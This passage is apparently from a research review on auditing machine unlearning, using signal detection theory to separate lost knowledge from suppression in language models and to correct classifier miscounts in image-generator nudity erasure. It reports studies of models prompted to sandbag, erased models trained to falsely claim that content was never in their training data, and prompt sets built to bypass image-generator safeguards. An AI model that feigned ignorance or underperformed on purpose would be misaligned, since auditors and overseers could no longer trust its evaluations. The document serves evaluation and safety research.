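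The inequalities above show when a guarantee rules out a capability. Let the test be any procedure that tries to draw the capability out of a model, with success counting as "present". F is the probability that it succeeds on a retrained model, and H the probability for the erased one. Suppose the guarantee has ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. If the procedure never succeeds on retrained models, it never succeeds on the erased model either. If it succeeds on 1% of retrained models, it can succeed on the erased model at most 1.1% of the time. But if it succeeds on 60% of retrained models, the guarantee allows a success rate of up to 64% on the erased one.

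A proof of removal therefore needs a small ε and δ, together with evidence that models trained without the forget set lack the capability. For TOFU's invented authors, the fine-tuned reference models can easily supply that evidence. For hazardous biology, a developer would have to show that a model trained on everything except the forget set could not work out the answers from ordinary textbooks. Even then, removal by RMU or NPO would remain unproven, because neither method comes with a certificate.

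## What a model's answers show about refusal and ignorance

Without a certificate, a developer has to test the model, and the simplest test is to ask it questions about the forget set. The model may refuse, reply "I don't know" or answer wrongly. Each of these replies can come from lost sensitivity or a shifted criterion, and the wording seldom shows which.

### Refusals, professed ignorance and wrong answers

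A refusal depends mainly on the request. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will refuse them whether or not it could answer, so a refusal is not evidence of ignorance.

A model that answers "I don't know" may still have the knowledge, because the amount of evidence it needs before it answers is adjustable. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) put the same factual questions to models under different instructions. Models refused more often when told to prefer "unanswered" to the risk of a wrong answer than when told to answer only if confident, although their knowledge was the same. Some erasure methods also train models to claim ignorance. The stock replies listed in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) include "That hasn't been included in my training data", which an erased model would then say about material that was in its training data. Claims of ignorance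 and safety refusals may even share a mechanism, since *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a dominant direction common to both in models' internal activations.

A model can give a wrong answer while still ranking the right one highly, even though a wrong answer is the kind that looks most like ignorance. NPO, which lowers the probability of the unwanted answer, may leave the other probabilities in much the same order. Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 60% and the best wrong name 10%. If NPO cuts the right name to 6%, the model's top answer is always wrong, but the right name still ranks near the top of thousands of possible names. This is a criterion shift confined to one answer, much like the shift Zheng and colleagues made by subtracting a constant from one class's score.

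### Test formats that separate reluctance from ignorance

A test can also distinguish between kinds of false answers. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) does this because some methods "erase" a fact by teaching the model false alternatives. Its multiple-choice questions offer the true answer, one false answer from the erasure training and several false answers that the model never trained on. If the method only hid the fact, the model should favour both the true answer and the trained false answer over the rest. If the fact is gone, the model should favour only the trained false answer. The yes-or-no part of the test is less precise because only 23 of its questions use true answers, and a hit rate of 50% on 23 questions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

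*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) tested an image-and-text model with 120 forced-choice questions about people it had been made to forget, requiring exactly one letter from A to D. It also recorded where the correct option ranked among the four. If the model doesn't know the answer, the correct option should be spread evenly across the ranks, whereas a method that pushes down the right answer should often leave it last. A model erased with the paper's own method, FASD, stayed close to chance. With 120 questions, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so a score of 25% is compatible with a residual d′ of up to about 0.3.

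A model that doesn't know the subject can also score above 25%, the score that *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) treats as the mark of successful unlearning, because the options themselves contain clues. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biosecurity questions, so someone who knows no biology could score 42% by always picking it. The small model gemma-2b-it got 172 questions right in all 24 possible orders of the options. When the researchers removed the question and showed only the options, it still got 39 of those 172 right in every order.

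A model's measured accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. An auditor can take the letter to which the model gives the highest probability (letter scoring) or the option whose full text has the highest average probability per token, which is a word or part of a word (text scoring). *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that further training restored an erased model's accuracy under letter scoring but not to a similar degree under text scoring.

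Adding an "I don't know" option makes a model's answers depend on its criterion again, which can be useful when the auditor also has the forced-choice score. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a model erased with NPO on WMDP's biosecurity questions. It scored 26% with four options, and when they added "I don't know" as a fifth, it chose that option more than 90% of the time. In free text it produced gibberish. They call this over-forgetting. The results are consistent with removal, but also with a model whose output breaks down whenever the topic comes up.

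*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) checks whether such choices are stable. It varies the question format, for instance by using lower-case letters for the options, and it shows the model an earlier choice and asks it to reconsider. Unstable choices would suggest that the model's claim of ignorance is superficial. Stability is less informative, because a model trained to always pick "I don't know" would be consistent whatever it knew.

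When answers come with confidence ratings, each confidence level acts as a separate threshold, so a single run gives several points on the ROC curve. The shape of the curve shows whether the two distributions are equally wide. With a language model, the auditor can use the probability of each answer instead of asking for a rating.

### Sensitivity and criterion measured in language models

Four studies from 2026 measured sensitivity and criterion in language models. None tested a model with an erased capability, but they show which interventions move the criterion and how much sensitivity changes with it.

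Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, treated a model's correct answers as the signal and its wrong answers as noise. The evidence was the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, which made 168,000 trials. (The temperature sets how randomly a model picks each token.)

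Cacioli predicted that temperature would shift only the criterion, c, as rewards and penalties do with human observers, but it also changed the AUC. For the base version of Llama 3 on trivia questions, c rose from −2.51 at the lowest temperature to −1.43 at the highest, and the AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%, but the probabilities of wrong answers became easier to distinguish from those of correct answers. This kind of AUC measures how well confidence tracks correctness, so it can rise while the model gets worse at answering. To measure residual knowledge, an auditor should instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to fixed true and false answers.

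In every condition, the evidence also varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones, by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.9. If erasure has only made a model reluctant, its d′ could therefore rise, as in the example with the faces, so auditors should compare whole ROC curves, or at least AUCs.

Dong and colleagues compared 44 open models on the same scale of evidence. They asked each model whether it would be wise to use a given tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and used a fixed rule to score how much the tool would help. The slope of a model's yes-rate against this score measures its sensitivity, and the score at which the fitted yes-rate crosses one half is its criterion, τ. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could determine well, 18 were conservative, meaning they answered yes less often than the rule warranted.

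The researchers also reversed the question, asking, for example, whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four of the 16 models tested this way, most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "No". A model whose capability has been erased could have the same preference, so a yes-or-no audit should include reversed questions.

Their training experiment bears more directly on erasure. They made a model readier to act by adding a fixed vector to its activations, then trained an ordinary copy of the model to match the altered model's answers. In Qwen3-8B, this moved the criterion τ from +2.33 to −2.11, while the slope went from 0.47 to 0.55. None of the four models trained this way showed a significant change in sensitivity, although for two of them the data could not rule out a meaningful one. Fine-tuning can therefore shift a model's criterion substantially while leaving its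 sensitivity roughly intact, as suppression requires. However, this shift was toward acting, and nobody has shown that erasure methods produce the opposite shift with as little effect on sensitivity.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured how refusals by 13 models changed with the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's request. They tested eight kinds of system prompt at three levels of clarity. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, so a lower c here means more refusals. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and the difference was in the same direction for all 13 models. The kind of prompt explained 29% of the variation in c left over by the other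 factors, but only 8% for d′.

A refusal rate therefore describes a model together with its system prompt, and an auditor who tests an erased model under one prompt can't assume the same rate under another. The d′ in this study measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, so a high value doesn't show whether the model could have answered. The measurements are somewhat rough. A language model classified the replies, and its labels matched a human rater's on 69% of a sample of 105. Three of the 13 models answered only 28 to 30 requests under each prompt.

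Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested the theory's central assumption, that changing response bias does not change d′. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Across 72 comparisons, changing the stated share moved c by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14, with no consistent direction. In the 24 comparisons where c did not move, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at both stated shares. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied freely, c shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in three.

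| Study | What changed | Criterion | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioli | Temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 (base Llama 3) | c from −2.51 to −1.43 | AUC from 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Dong and colleagues | Training on a steered copy (Qwen3-8B) | τ from +2.33 to −2.11 | Slope from 0.47 to 0.55, not significant |
| Gupta and Tanwisuth | System prompts from vague to explicit with a default action | c from 0.51 to 0.36 | d′ from 2.36 to 2.41, not significant |
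| Laubrock | Stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% | Average change in c of 1.19 | Average change in d′ of 0.14 |

Laubrock's method can also be used to test a model that never says yes. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so its hit and false-alarm rates were almost useless. Laubrock instead calculated d′ from the AUC of the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers for each text. An auditor could do the same with a model that answers "no" to everything after erasure. If the difference in favor of "no" is reliably smaller for true statements than for false ones, the model still has some of the knowledge.

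A d′ near zero, by contrast, is weaker evidence that the knowledge is lost. Post-training lowered the d′ of the models' answers by 0.34 on average, but classifiers trained on the models' activations could still tell the texts apart.

### Scoring worse than chance

Neuropsychologists use symptom validity testing to detect feigned memory loss. A patient studies a list, then sees pairs of items and has to pick the one from the list in each pair. Someone with no memory of the list should be right about half the time. With 100 pairs, guessing gives 35 or fewer correct answers only about 0.2% of the time. Scoring reliably below chance requires information about the answers, so a patient who scores 35 very probably recognises the right items and avoids them.

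The more options each question has, the more likely a guesser is to get every question wrong. Over 20 questions, this happens about once in a million tries with two options, 0.3% of the time with four and 12% of the time with ten. The test also misses most fakers, because a careful one can aim to score at chance, but an honest patient rarely scores low enough to be mistaken for a faker.

In signal detection terms, a below-chance score is a negative d′. Misleading cues can produce one, but a general reluctance to say yes cannot, because it affects true and false statements alike. In Laubrock's study, several models reliably judged human texts to be more AI-like than AI texts, without being told to fail. The models had information that separated the two kinds of text but interpreted it backwards. For post-trained Qwen3-8B on newspaper texts, d′ was about −1.0.

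If an erasure method replaces the true answer with a false one, the model will pick the false one whenever it is an option, and so will score far below chance without knowing the truth. A model that never learned the topic can also score below chance if the wrong options look plausible. An auditor should therefore keep the false answers taught during erasure out of the test, and compare the model's score with a reference model's as well as with chance.

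In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the test on language models told to underperform. Three small models each answered 500 ten-option questions in four subjects, giving 12 combinations of model and subject. Chance was 10%, and a score had to fall to roughly 6% to count as significantly below it. None did, and the lowest was 15.6%.

Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini largely ignored the instruction to do badly. Llama-3-8B followed it by favoring the middle letters, choosing E 32% of the time and F 26%. Under this instruction, its accuracy on physics questions whose correct answer was E rose by 33 percentage points. The other two models could still avoid right answers. When told to pick the least likely option, Qwen scored 2.4% in economics, down from its normal 54.6%.

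In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) rotated the options to check whether the letters, rather than the content of the questions, explained Llama's behaviour. Llama chose E for 51% of the questions in the original order and 50% after rotation. With rotated options, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. The preregistered test on single questions was ambiguous, because Llama repeated the same letter for only 37% of them and the study had required more than half. Llama seems to have favoured a region of the list rather than one letter.

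These models were following an instruction and had not had knowledge erased, and larger models may hide knowledge more skilfully. Letter choice still matters when testing erased models, because one that always answers "A" scores exactly 25% on a balanced four-option test, whatever knowledge it retains. Llama scored below chance on the questions where the correct answer was A, and someone who looked only at those questions might have mistaken this for deliberate avoidance. Auditors should report how often a model picks each letter alongside its accuracy.

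### Asking in another language

In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) asked whether erasure in one language carries over to others. They used a translated version of TOFU and a method called UNLEARN, which subtracts the part of a model's weights associated with the unwanted facts. They kept TOFU's comparison with a reference model and counted a p-value above 0.1 as a pass.

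After erasure in English, Llama 3 passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Latin-script Hindi but failed in native-script Hindi (p = 0.04). After erasure in native-script Hindi, it passed only in native-script Hindi.

A pass or fail doesn't show how large the difference is. If each test used all 400 questions in the forget set, the p-values correspond to the gaps below between the two models' cumulative distributions of truth ratios. A gap under about 0.087 passes.

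| Language of the questions | Before erasure | After erasure in English | After erasure in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Italian | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Hindi, native script | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Hindi, Latin alphabet | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Erasure in English also closed most of the gap in native-script Hindi, and failed there only narrowly. Erasure in Hindi left well over half of the gap in Italian, which is much stronger evidence that the facts were still affecting the model's answers. Some of the remaining gaps may reflect general damage, because the model's combined score for other abilities in native-script Hindi fell from 0.41 to 0.28 after erasure in English.

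Poor translation probably doesn't explain the pattern, because bilingual reviewers approved at least 93% of a sample in every language. Lizzo and Heck trace the pattern to the weights. Removing a component shared by the languages caused forgetting in all of them, while removing a component specific to one language mainly affected that language. They tested only one erasure method across languages, and only on invented facts, but an audit in a single language can't support a claim about the others.

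### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks record only the answer a model gives when it picks the most probable token at every step. Deployed models usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so an answer that the benchmark never sees may still come up now and then. Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of k answers to the same question:

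leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

Each S measures how closely one answer matches the erased one. If S is 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, and every answer leaks with probability p, then leak@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a leak probability of 1%, there is a 72% chance of at least one leak in 128 answers. To get a stable estimate, Reisizadeh and colleagues generate 200 answers per question and average the maximum S over all subsets of size k.

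The number of answers mattered little when the model was restricted to its most probable tokens, but a great deal when it could choose from all tokens. This suggests that erasure often suppresses only the first revealing token of an answer. Once the model happens to produce that token, it gives the rest of the answer with high confidence, which looks more like a raised criterion than lost knowledge.

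The table shows the results for a one-billion-parameter model on TOFU, with unrestricted sampling. Each figure is the share of questions for which a separate language model judged that at least one answer implied the correct one.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 64% | 89% |
| Erased with NPO | 21% | 48% | 75% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 17% | 38% | 62% |
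| Erased with BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 11% | 31% | 55% |
| Erased with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4% |

The retrained model was not trained on the forget set, yet it "leaked" the answers to 62% of the questions after 128 attempts. It must have guessed them, or the judging model accepted wrong answers. The rising figures therefore don't by themselves show, as Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude, that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. One of their news questions asks which number will replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The correct number, 669, is not hard to guess, and a model retrained without the article produced it among 64 answers.

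If an audit reports that a model knows an answer whenever any of k attempts produces it, the original model gives the hit rate and the retrained model gives the false-alarm rate. Going from one attempt to 128 moves the audit's criterion, c, from 0.76 to −0.76, so it reports knowledge much more readily. Its sensitivity, d′, also rises from 0.40 to 0.90, but most of the increase in reported leaks comes from the change in criterion. NPO leaks modestly more than the retrained model, by 4 points with one attempt and 12 with 128, while BLUR-NPO leaks less than the retrained model throughout.

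The problem is worse with multiple choice. A model that picks randomly among four options has a 90% chance of choosing the correct one at least once in eight attempts, so a rising leak@k on such questions is weak evidence of knowledge. Free-text answers are more informative, and a model that had undergone unlearning with RMU also leaked more in free text when sampling was more random.

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE-GradDiff, a method that samples answers during erasure and adds the revealing ones to the forget set. They present its near-zero leakage as a success, and the model's performance on other questions did not suffer. However, 4% is far below the retrained model's score, which shows what ignorance would give. By the logic of symptom validity testing, the model may be avoiding answers it can still recognise. It may also be giving fixed or irrelevant replies to the forgotten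 questions, which would keep the score low even if it no longer knew the answers.

### Chance on every format

Suppose an erased model passes all of these tests. In every language, it answers yes to true and false statements equally often and matches a reference model on forced-choice questions, with no bias toward any answer letter. Repeated sampling recovers no more knowledge from it than from the reference model. Removing the knowledge would produce these results, but so would suppressing it deeply enough that it didn't influence any answer.

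How much such a result should reassure a developer depends on how often a suppressed model would pass. Suppose, as before, that 80% of erased models retain the capability. If 95% of the models that lost it pass every format, and 30% of those that retain it do too, then 56% of the models that pass still have the capability. If only 3% of those that retain it pass, 11% do. Nobody has measured this pass rate for real erasure methods, and more questions of the same kind can't reveal it, because a deeply suppressed model answers all of them as an ignorant one would. Estimating it requires models whose true state is known from their training, or evidence other than ordinary answers, such as the model's activations or the results of a deliberate attempt to restore the capability.

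## How image classifiers miscount an erased concept

To check whether they have erased a concept from an image generator, researchers usually have the erased model generate one or more images for each prompt in a list. They then run an output classifier, a separate program that decides whether an image contains the concept, and report the share of images it flags. Researchers most often test for nudity, and they usually use NudeNet, a free program that looks for exposed body parts and gives each one it finds a confidence between 0 and 1. Q16, another common classifier, judges more generally whether an image is inappropriate.

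Even a perfect count would measure only what the model draws. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) presents EBSG, a method that steers each image away from nudity while the model generates it. On one set of prompts, EBSG cut the share of fully nude images from 33% to 1.4% without changing any of the model's weights, so the model itself kept its ability to generate nudity.

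The count also depends on chance, because a generator starts each image from random noise. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) took prompts for which a model had produced an image without the erased concept, and changed only the starting noise. With some erasure methods, the concept came back in as many as 55% of the new images. A single clean image is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

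### From flagged images to a true rate

The classifier is an observer with its own errors. In this section, H is the share of images containing the concept that the classifier flags, and F is the share of images without the concept that it flags. If p is the share of images that really contain the concept, the share flagged is

q = pH + (1 − p)F

and solving for p gives

p = (q − F)/(H − F)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

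Suppose a classifier flags 5% of an erased model's images and has a false-alarm rate F of 0.02. If its hit rate H is 0.88, the concept is present in an estimated 3.5% of the images. But erasure often distorts images, and a classifier may not recognise a distorted version of the concept. If H falls to 0.40, the same 5% gives an estimate of 7.9%. A lower H also makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by H − F magnifies the sampling error. With 1,000 images, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points when H is 0.88 and 1.8 points when it is 0.40.

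Sampling error aside, a classifier can rank erasure methods in the wrong order only if its error rates differ between methods. If two erased models have the same H and F, the difference between their flagged shares is (p₁ − p₂)(H − F), so the model with less of the concept gets the lower count.

Some studies report the proportional fall in flagged images instead of the count. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this the erasure score. When F is close to zero and H is constant, H cancels out and the score is right. When H changes, the score can count damage as erasure. A method that left the concept in every image but reduced H from 0.57 to 0.40 would get an erasure score of 30%.

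### What the detectors miss

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested the common classifiers on images whose content they knew. The classifier NudeNet missed 50% of the nude images in its own dataset, 49% of those from LAION (the web collection used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion) and 43% of those generated by Stable Diffusion.

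Each test set had equal numbers of images with and without nudity, so the false-alarm rates can be calculated from the accuracy and hit rates that Liu and colleagues published. The hit and false-alarm rates then determine d′ and c. The table also includes two other classifiers, CLIP and MultClf. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, and here it classified an image as nude if the image matched "nude" better than "properly dressed". Liu and colleagues trained MultClf to replace the other classifiers.

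| Classifier | Images | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Its own dataset | 0.50 | 0.005 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| NudeNet | LAION | 0.51 | 0.007 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| NudeNet | Generated | 0.57 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Q16 | Generated | 0.06 | 0.008 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| CLIP comparison | Generated | 0.99 | 0.44 | 2.7 | −1.2 |
| MultClf | NudeNet's dataset | 0.99 | 0.13 | 3.5 | −0.7 |
| MultClf | Generated | 0.99 | 0.007 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

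NudeNet and the CLIP comparison have similar sensitivity and almost the same accuracy on generated images, 78.3% and 77.9%. If an erased model produced nudity in 5% of its images, though, NudeNet would flag about 3% of all its images and the CLIP comparison about 46%. The accuracy figures don't explain this difference, which arises because the classifiers' criteria are on opposite sides of the midpoint. NudeNet tends to miss nudity, while the CLIP comparison tends to flag images that contain none.

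Q16 has a more serious problem, because it misses so many nude generated images that if it flagged 5% of a set, about 85% of the set would contain nudity. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because generated images differ too much from the real ones Q16 learned from. Q16 also has to recognise other inappropriate content, such as violence and hate symbols, and a test on nudity alone may not show how well it does that.

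Classifiers also miscount concrete objects. Researchers use ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to check whether an object has been erased. It missed 2% of parachutes in photographs from the collection it was trained on, 16.5% in LAION images and 30% in generated images. Its miss rates for churches were 26%, 44% and 24%, in the same order. It made almost no false alarms for either object.

These miss rates are approximate. Liu and colleagues generated images from prompts with and without the target words, and some of NudeNet's apparent misses may be images in which Stable Diffusion did not produce what the prompt described. MultClf's high hit rate on the same images suggests that this was uncommon, but MultClf learned from images produced in the same way and could have picked up other differences between the two kinds of prompt.

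More importantly, the generated test images all came from the original model. The rates therefore measure how the classifiers perform before erasure, but the correction formula needs H and F for images generated after erasure.

### What the detectors flag by mistake

NudeNet counts were too high in *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whereas the few false alarms in this audit suggest they should be too low. The *VisualErase* method trains Stable Diffusion on pairs of images, one with the concept and one edited to remove it, so that the model learns to turn the first into the second. After nudity was erased this way, a recovery attempt searched for prompts that would bring it back. NudeNet flagged the resulting images in 36 of 118 cases, while a stricter protocol designed by the same researchers flagged none.

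Xiang and colleagues list false positives from NudeNet that include blurs resembling censorship, male torsos, fully covered people, suits of armour and puppets. They saw similar mistakes with other concepts. An object classifier mistook fishing scenes and generic fish for a tench, a species they had erased, so they published no success rates for it. A celebrity detector counted eight images from three kinds of recovery attempt as successes for the singer Taylor Swift. Xiang and colleagues say none of them looks like her, but they left all eight in their published rates. They describe checking only the images that the detector flagged, which can lower a count but not raise it, because it leaves out the images that the detector missed.

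The stricter protocol combines NudeNet with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that answers questions about an image. One question is whether explicit anatomy is recognisable, and another is about the composition as a whole. The answer to each must favour "yes" by a set margin. The protocol also requires either a larger margin on the anatomy question or a NudeNet confidence of at least 0.70. Because an image must meet all three conditions, the protocol has a conservative criterion for "present".

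This reluctance shows in the calibration data, where the protocol had 15 hits, 4 misses, no false alarms and 64 correct rejections on 83 labelled images. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to the hits and false alarms and 1 to each total, which avoids a false-alarm rate of zero. It gives H = 15.5/20 = 0.775 and F = 0.5/65 = 0.008, so d′ is about 3.2 and c about 0.8. Xiang and colleagues say they chose to avoid false alarms because they wanted to measure recognisable nudity.

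The calibration set is too small for much confidence in these figures. Zero false alarms in 64 images is compatible, at the 95% level, with a false-alarm rate as high as 4.6%. If the protocol flagged 5% of a model's images and H were 0.79, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.3%, depending on F. The hit rate is even less certain, since 15 hits in 19 images is compatible with a rate anywhere from 54% to 94%. Xiang and colleagues also chose the protocol's thresholds using these 83 labels and left out images they could not label clearly. Both choices make the protocol look better than it would on new images.

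None of the 118 cases was flagged. Allowing for sampling error and an H of 0.79, this suggests that fewer than about 3% of them contained recognisable nudity. NudeNet's figure of 31% was therefore almost certainly too high by the protocol's definition.

### Why the two audits disagree

NudeNet seems to flag too few images in Liu and colleagues' results and too many in Xiang and colleagues'. Much of the disagreement is probably due to the teams using different images without nudity.

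Xiang and colleagues also tested the original Stable Diffusion on the 118 prompts, all meant to produce nudity. NudeNet flagged 94.1% of the cases and the stricter protocol flagged 35.6%. If the protocol catches 79% of the nude images, about 45% of the cases contained nudity by its definition. NudeNet must then have flagged at least 89% of the cases without nudity. In Liu and colleagues' test, it wrongly flagged only 0.2% of generated images.

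In Liu and colleagues' test, the images without nudity came from prompts that did not ask for it, so most were easy to reject. Prompts that ask for nudity often produce images much closer to the classifier's decision boundary, such as someone in underwear, a bare-chested man or a body seen from an odd angle. In signal detection terms, the two audits used different no-signal distributions, so a false-alarm rate measured in one cannot be applied to the other.

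The definitions of nudity differ too. Liu and colleagues count an exposed male chest as a sensitive body part, but Xiang and colleagues do not. Kil and colleagues classify a topless person wearing trousers as partly nude, and their safety rate counts partial nudity as a success. Xiang and colleagues count visible breasts as a failure. If a method only put trousers on every figure, Kil and colleagues could rate it a complete success and Xiang and colleagues a complete failure.

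### The threshold and the order of methods

NudeNet outputs a graded confidence score, so its H and F also depend on where researchers set the threshold. Recent papers use quite different thresholds and count different things. The table shows their results for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, two collections of prompts designed to get past safeguards.

| Paper | NudeNet threshold | What it counts | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
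|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 0.45 | Flagged cases | 96.8% | 70.9% |
| *HOSE* | 0.7 | Exposed body parts | 231 parts | Not tested |
| Kil and colleagues | 0.8 | Flagged images | 63.3% | 87.1% |

Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of flags on a fixed set of images, but on MMA-Diffusion the paper with the higher threshold reports more flags. The two papers must also differ in something else, such as the body parts they count, the prompts they select or the settings they use to generate images. Knowing both thresholds is therefore not enough to compare NudeNet counts across papers.

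The choice of threshold can also change which method looks best. Suppose one erased model still produces obvious nudity in 5% of its images, to which NudeNet gives a confidence of 0.9. Another produces blurred or partial nudity in 20%, with a confidence of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.45, the counts are 5% and 20%, so the first model looks better. At 0.7 or 0.8, they are 5% and 0%, so the second does. Publishing the confidence for every image would let readers draw the whole ROC curve and see whether a ranking depends on the threshold.

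The total also depends on which body parts are counted. In *HOSE*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) count every body part that NudeNet detects, including bellies, armpits and feet. On that count, their method, also called HOSE, reduces detections from the original model's 560 to 116, which they report as an 80% reduction, and ranks third among the six methods they compare. If only genitals, female breasts, buttocks and anuses are counted, the original has 285 detections and HOSE has 63, which puts it fourth, behind the older method ESD with 52. HOSE also leaves 56 detections of female breasts, more than any of the other five methods. Much of its good total comes from low counts of male chests and armpits.

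Wei and colleagues also report the share of images judged harmful using both NudeNet and Q16. On this measure, UCE is second best of the six methods, although its images have the most body parts. ESD cut the number of body parts by 74% but reduced the share of harmful images only from 3.86% to 3.49%. These models had violence erased along with nudity, so the two measures may partly reflect different concepts.

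Two studies scored the same images with both NudeNet and a vision-language judge, so readers can compare how each scorer ranks the methods. In the table, STEREO and SalUn retrain the generator, RECE edits its weights directly, and SAFREE and SGF steer generation without changing the weights. Xiang and colleagues' figures come from a recovery attempt that uses no text prompt, and Kil and colleagues' figures come from the MMA-Diffusion prompts.

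| Study | Method | Flagged by NudeNet | Nude according to the vision-language judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, 118 cases | None | 100% | 42.4% |
| | STEREO | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| | SalUn | 73.7% | 47.5% |
| | VisualErase | 19.5% | 0% |
| Kil and colleagues, 1,000 images | None | 87.1% | 63.8% |
| | RECE | 46.7% | 16.4% |
| | EBSG | 42.5% | 15.4% |
| | SAFREE with SGF | 12.5% | 18.6% |

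In Xiang and colleagues' results, SalUn has the second-lowest NudeNet count of the nine erased models but ties for the highest under their stricter protocol. In Kil and colleagues' study, NudeNet flags EBSG's images more than three times as often as those from SAFREE with SGF, but the judge finds slightly less full nudity in EBSG's. On another set of 151 prompts, NudeNet flags 6% of the images from SAFREE with SGF, while the judge labels 26% fully nude.

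These changes in order would be very unlikely if the classifiers had applied the same definition, with the same H and F, to every method. The different definitions partly explain them. EBSG may turn full nudity into partial nudity, which NudeNet still flags. Erasure may also make the remaining nudity easier or harder to detect. SalUn damaged general image quality more than any other method in the VisualErase comparison, which could have lowered NudeNet's hit rate on its images.

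Both teams also designed the classifier they prefer, and in both cases their own method scores better under the new classifier. Under the prompt-searching recovery attempt, VisualErase ranks behind STEREO, SalUn and AdvUnlearn when NudeNet classifies the images, but level with the best method under the stricter protocol. The new classifiers may well be more accurate, but independent human labels for the images on which the old and new classifiers disagree would be stronger evidence than the new classifiers' results.

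### Training against the detector

A classifier that helps to train the erased model is a poor choice for testing it. Komaei Koma and colleagues, for example, use a frozen classifier to guide erasure. Their method generates images from many samples of starting noise, and the classifier estimates the probability that each image contains the concept. Training then weights each sample in proportion to this probability, to avoid wasting effort on noise that already produces clean images. They report that the method reduced the rate at which nudity came back with new noise by 67% on average.

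The weighting also means that images the classifier misses have little effect on training. Suppose a model produces 100 nude images and the classifier recognises 57 of them, which is NudeNet's rate on generated images. If erasure removed all 57 and nothing else, the same classifier would flag none of the remaining 43. Its hit rate would then be zero, so the earlier 57% could not be used to correct the count. In practice, erasing the recognised images would probably remove some of the others too, since they have features in common.

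VisualErase uses detectors less directly, to make its training pairs. For nudity, it uses NudeNet to select the regions to cover with clothing, so training may leave alone any exposed region that NudeNet misses. NudeNet is also part of the protocol for evaluating the result. For Taylor Swift, it uses the celebrity detector to find the face to replace, to confirm that the replacement no longer resembles her, and later to measure whether the erased model still draws her.

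It is hard to tell how much this overlap distorts the published results. Kil and colleagues report that SGF also uses NudeNet during generation, which might explain why NudeNet flags so few of its images. But Safe Denoiser, another addition to SAFREE that uses NudeNet, did worse than SAFREE alone on MMA-Diffusion, where NudeNet flagged 50% of Safe Denoiser's images and 32% of SAFREE's. VisualErase did worse than three rival methods on one NudeNet test, so the shared detector doesn't seem to have helped it much there.

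Switching to another classifier for the test is an improvement, but it may not be enough, because two classifiers trained on similar photographs may fail on the same generated images. The test is most convincing when the second classifier is known to recognise images that the first one misses.

### Ruined images

The count can also fall because the model no longer draws anything recognisable. NudeNet looks for body parts, and Kil and colleagues show that it labels an image of pure noise as safe. Their vision-language judge therefore sorts images into four groups: fully nude, partly nude, safe, and not relevant. For nudity, "not relevant" means that no person is visible.

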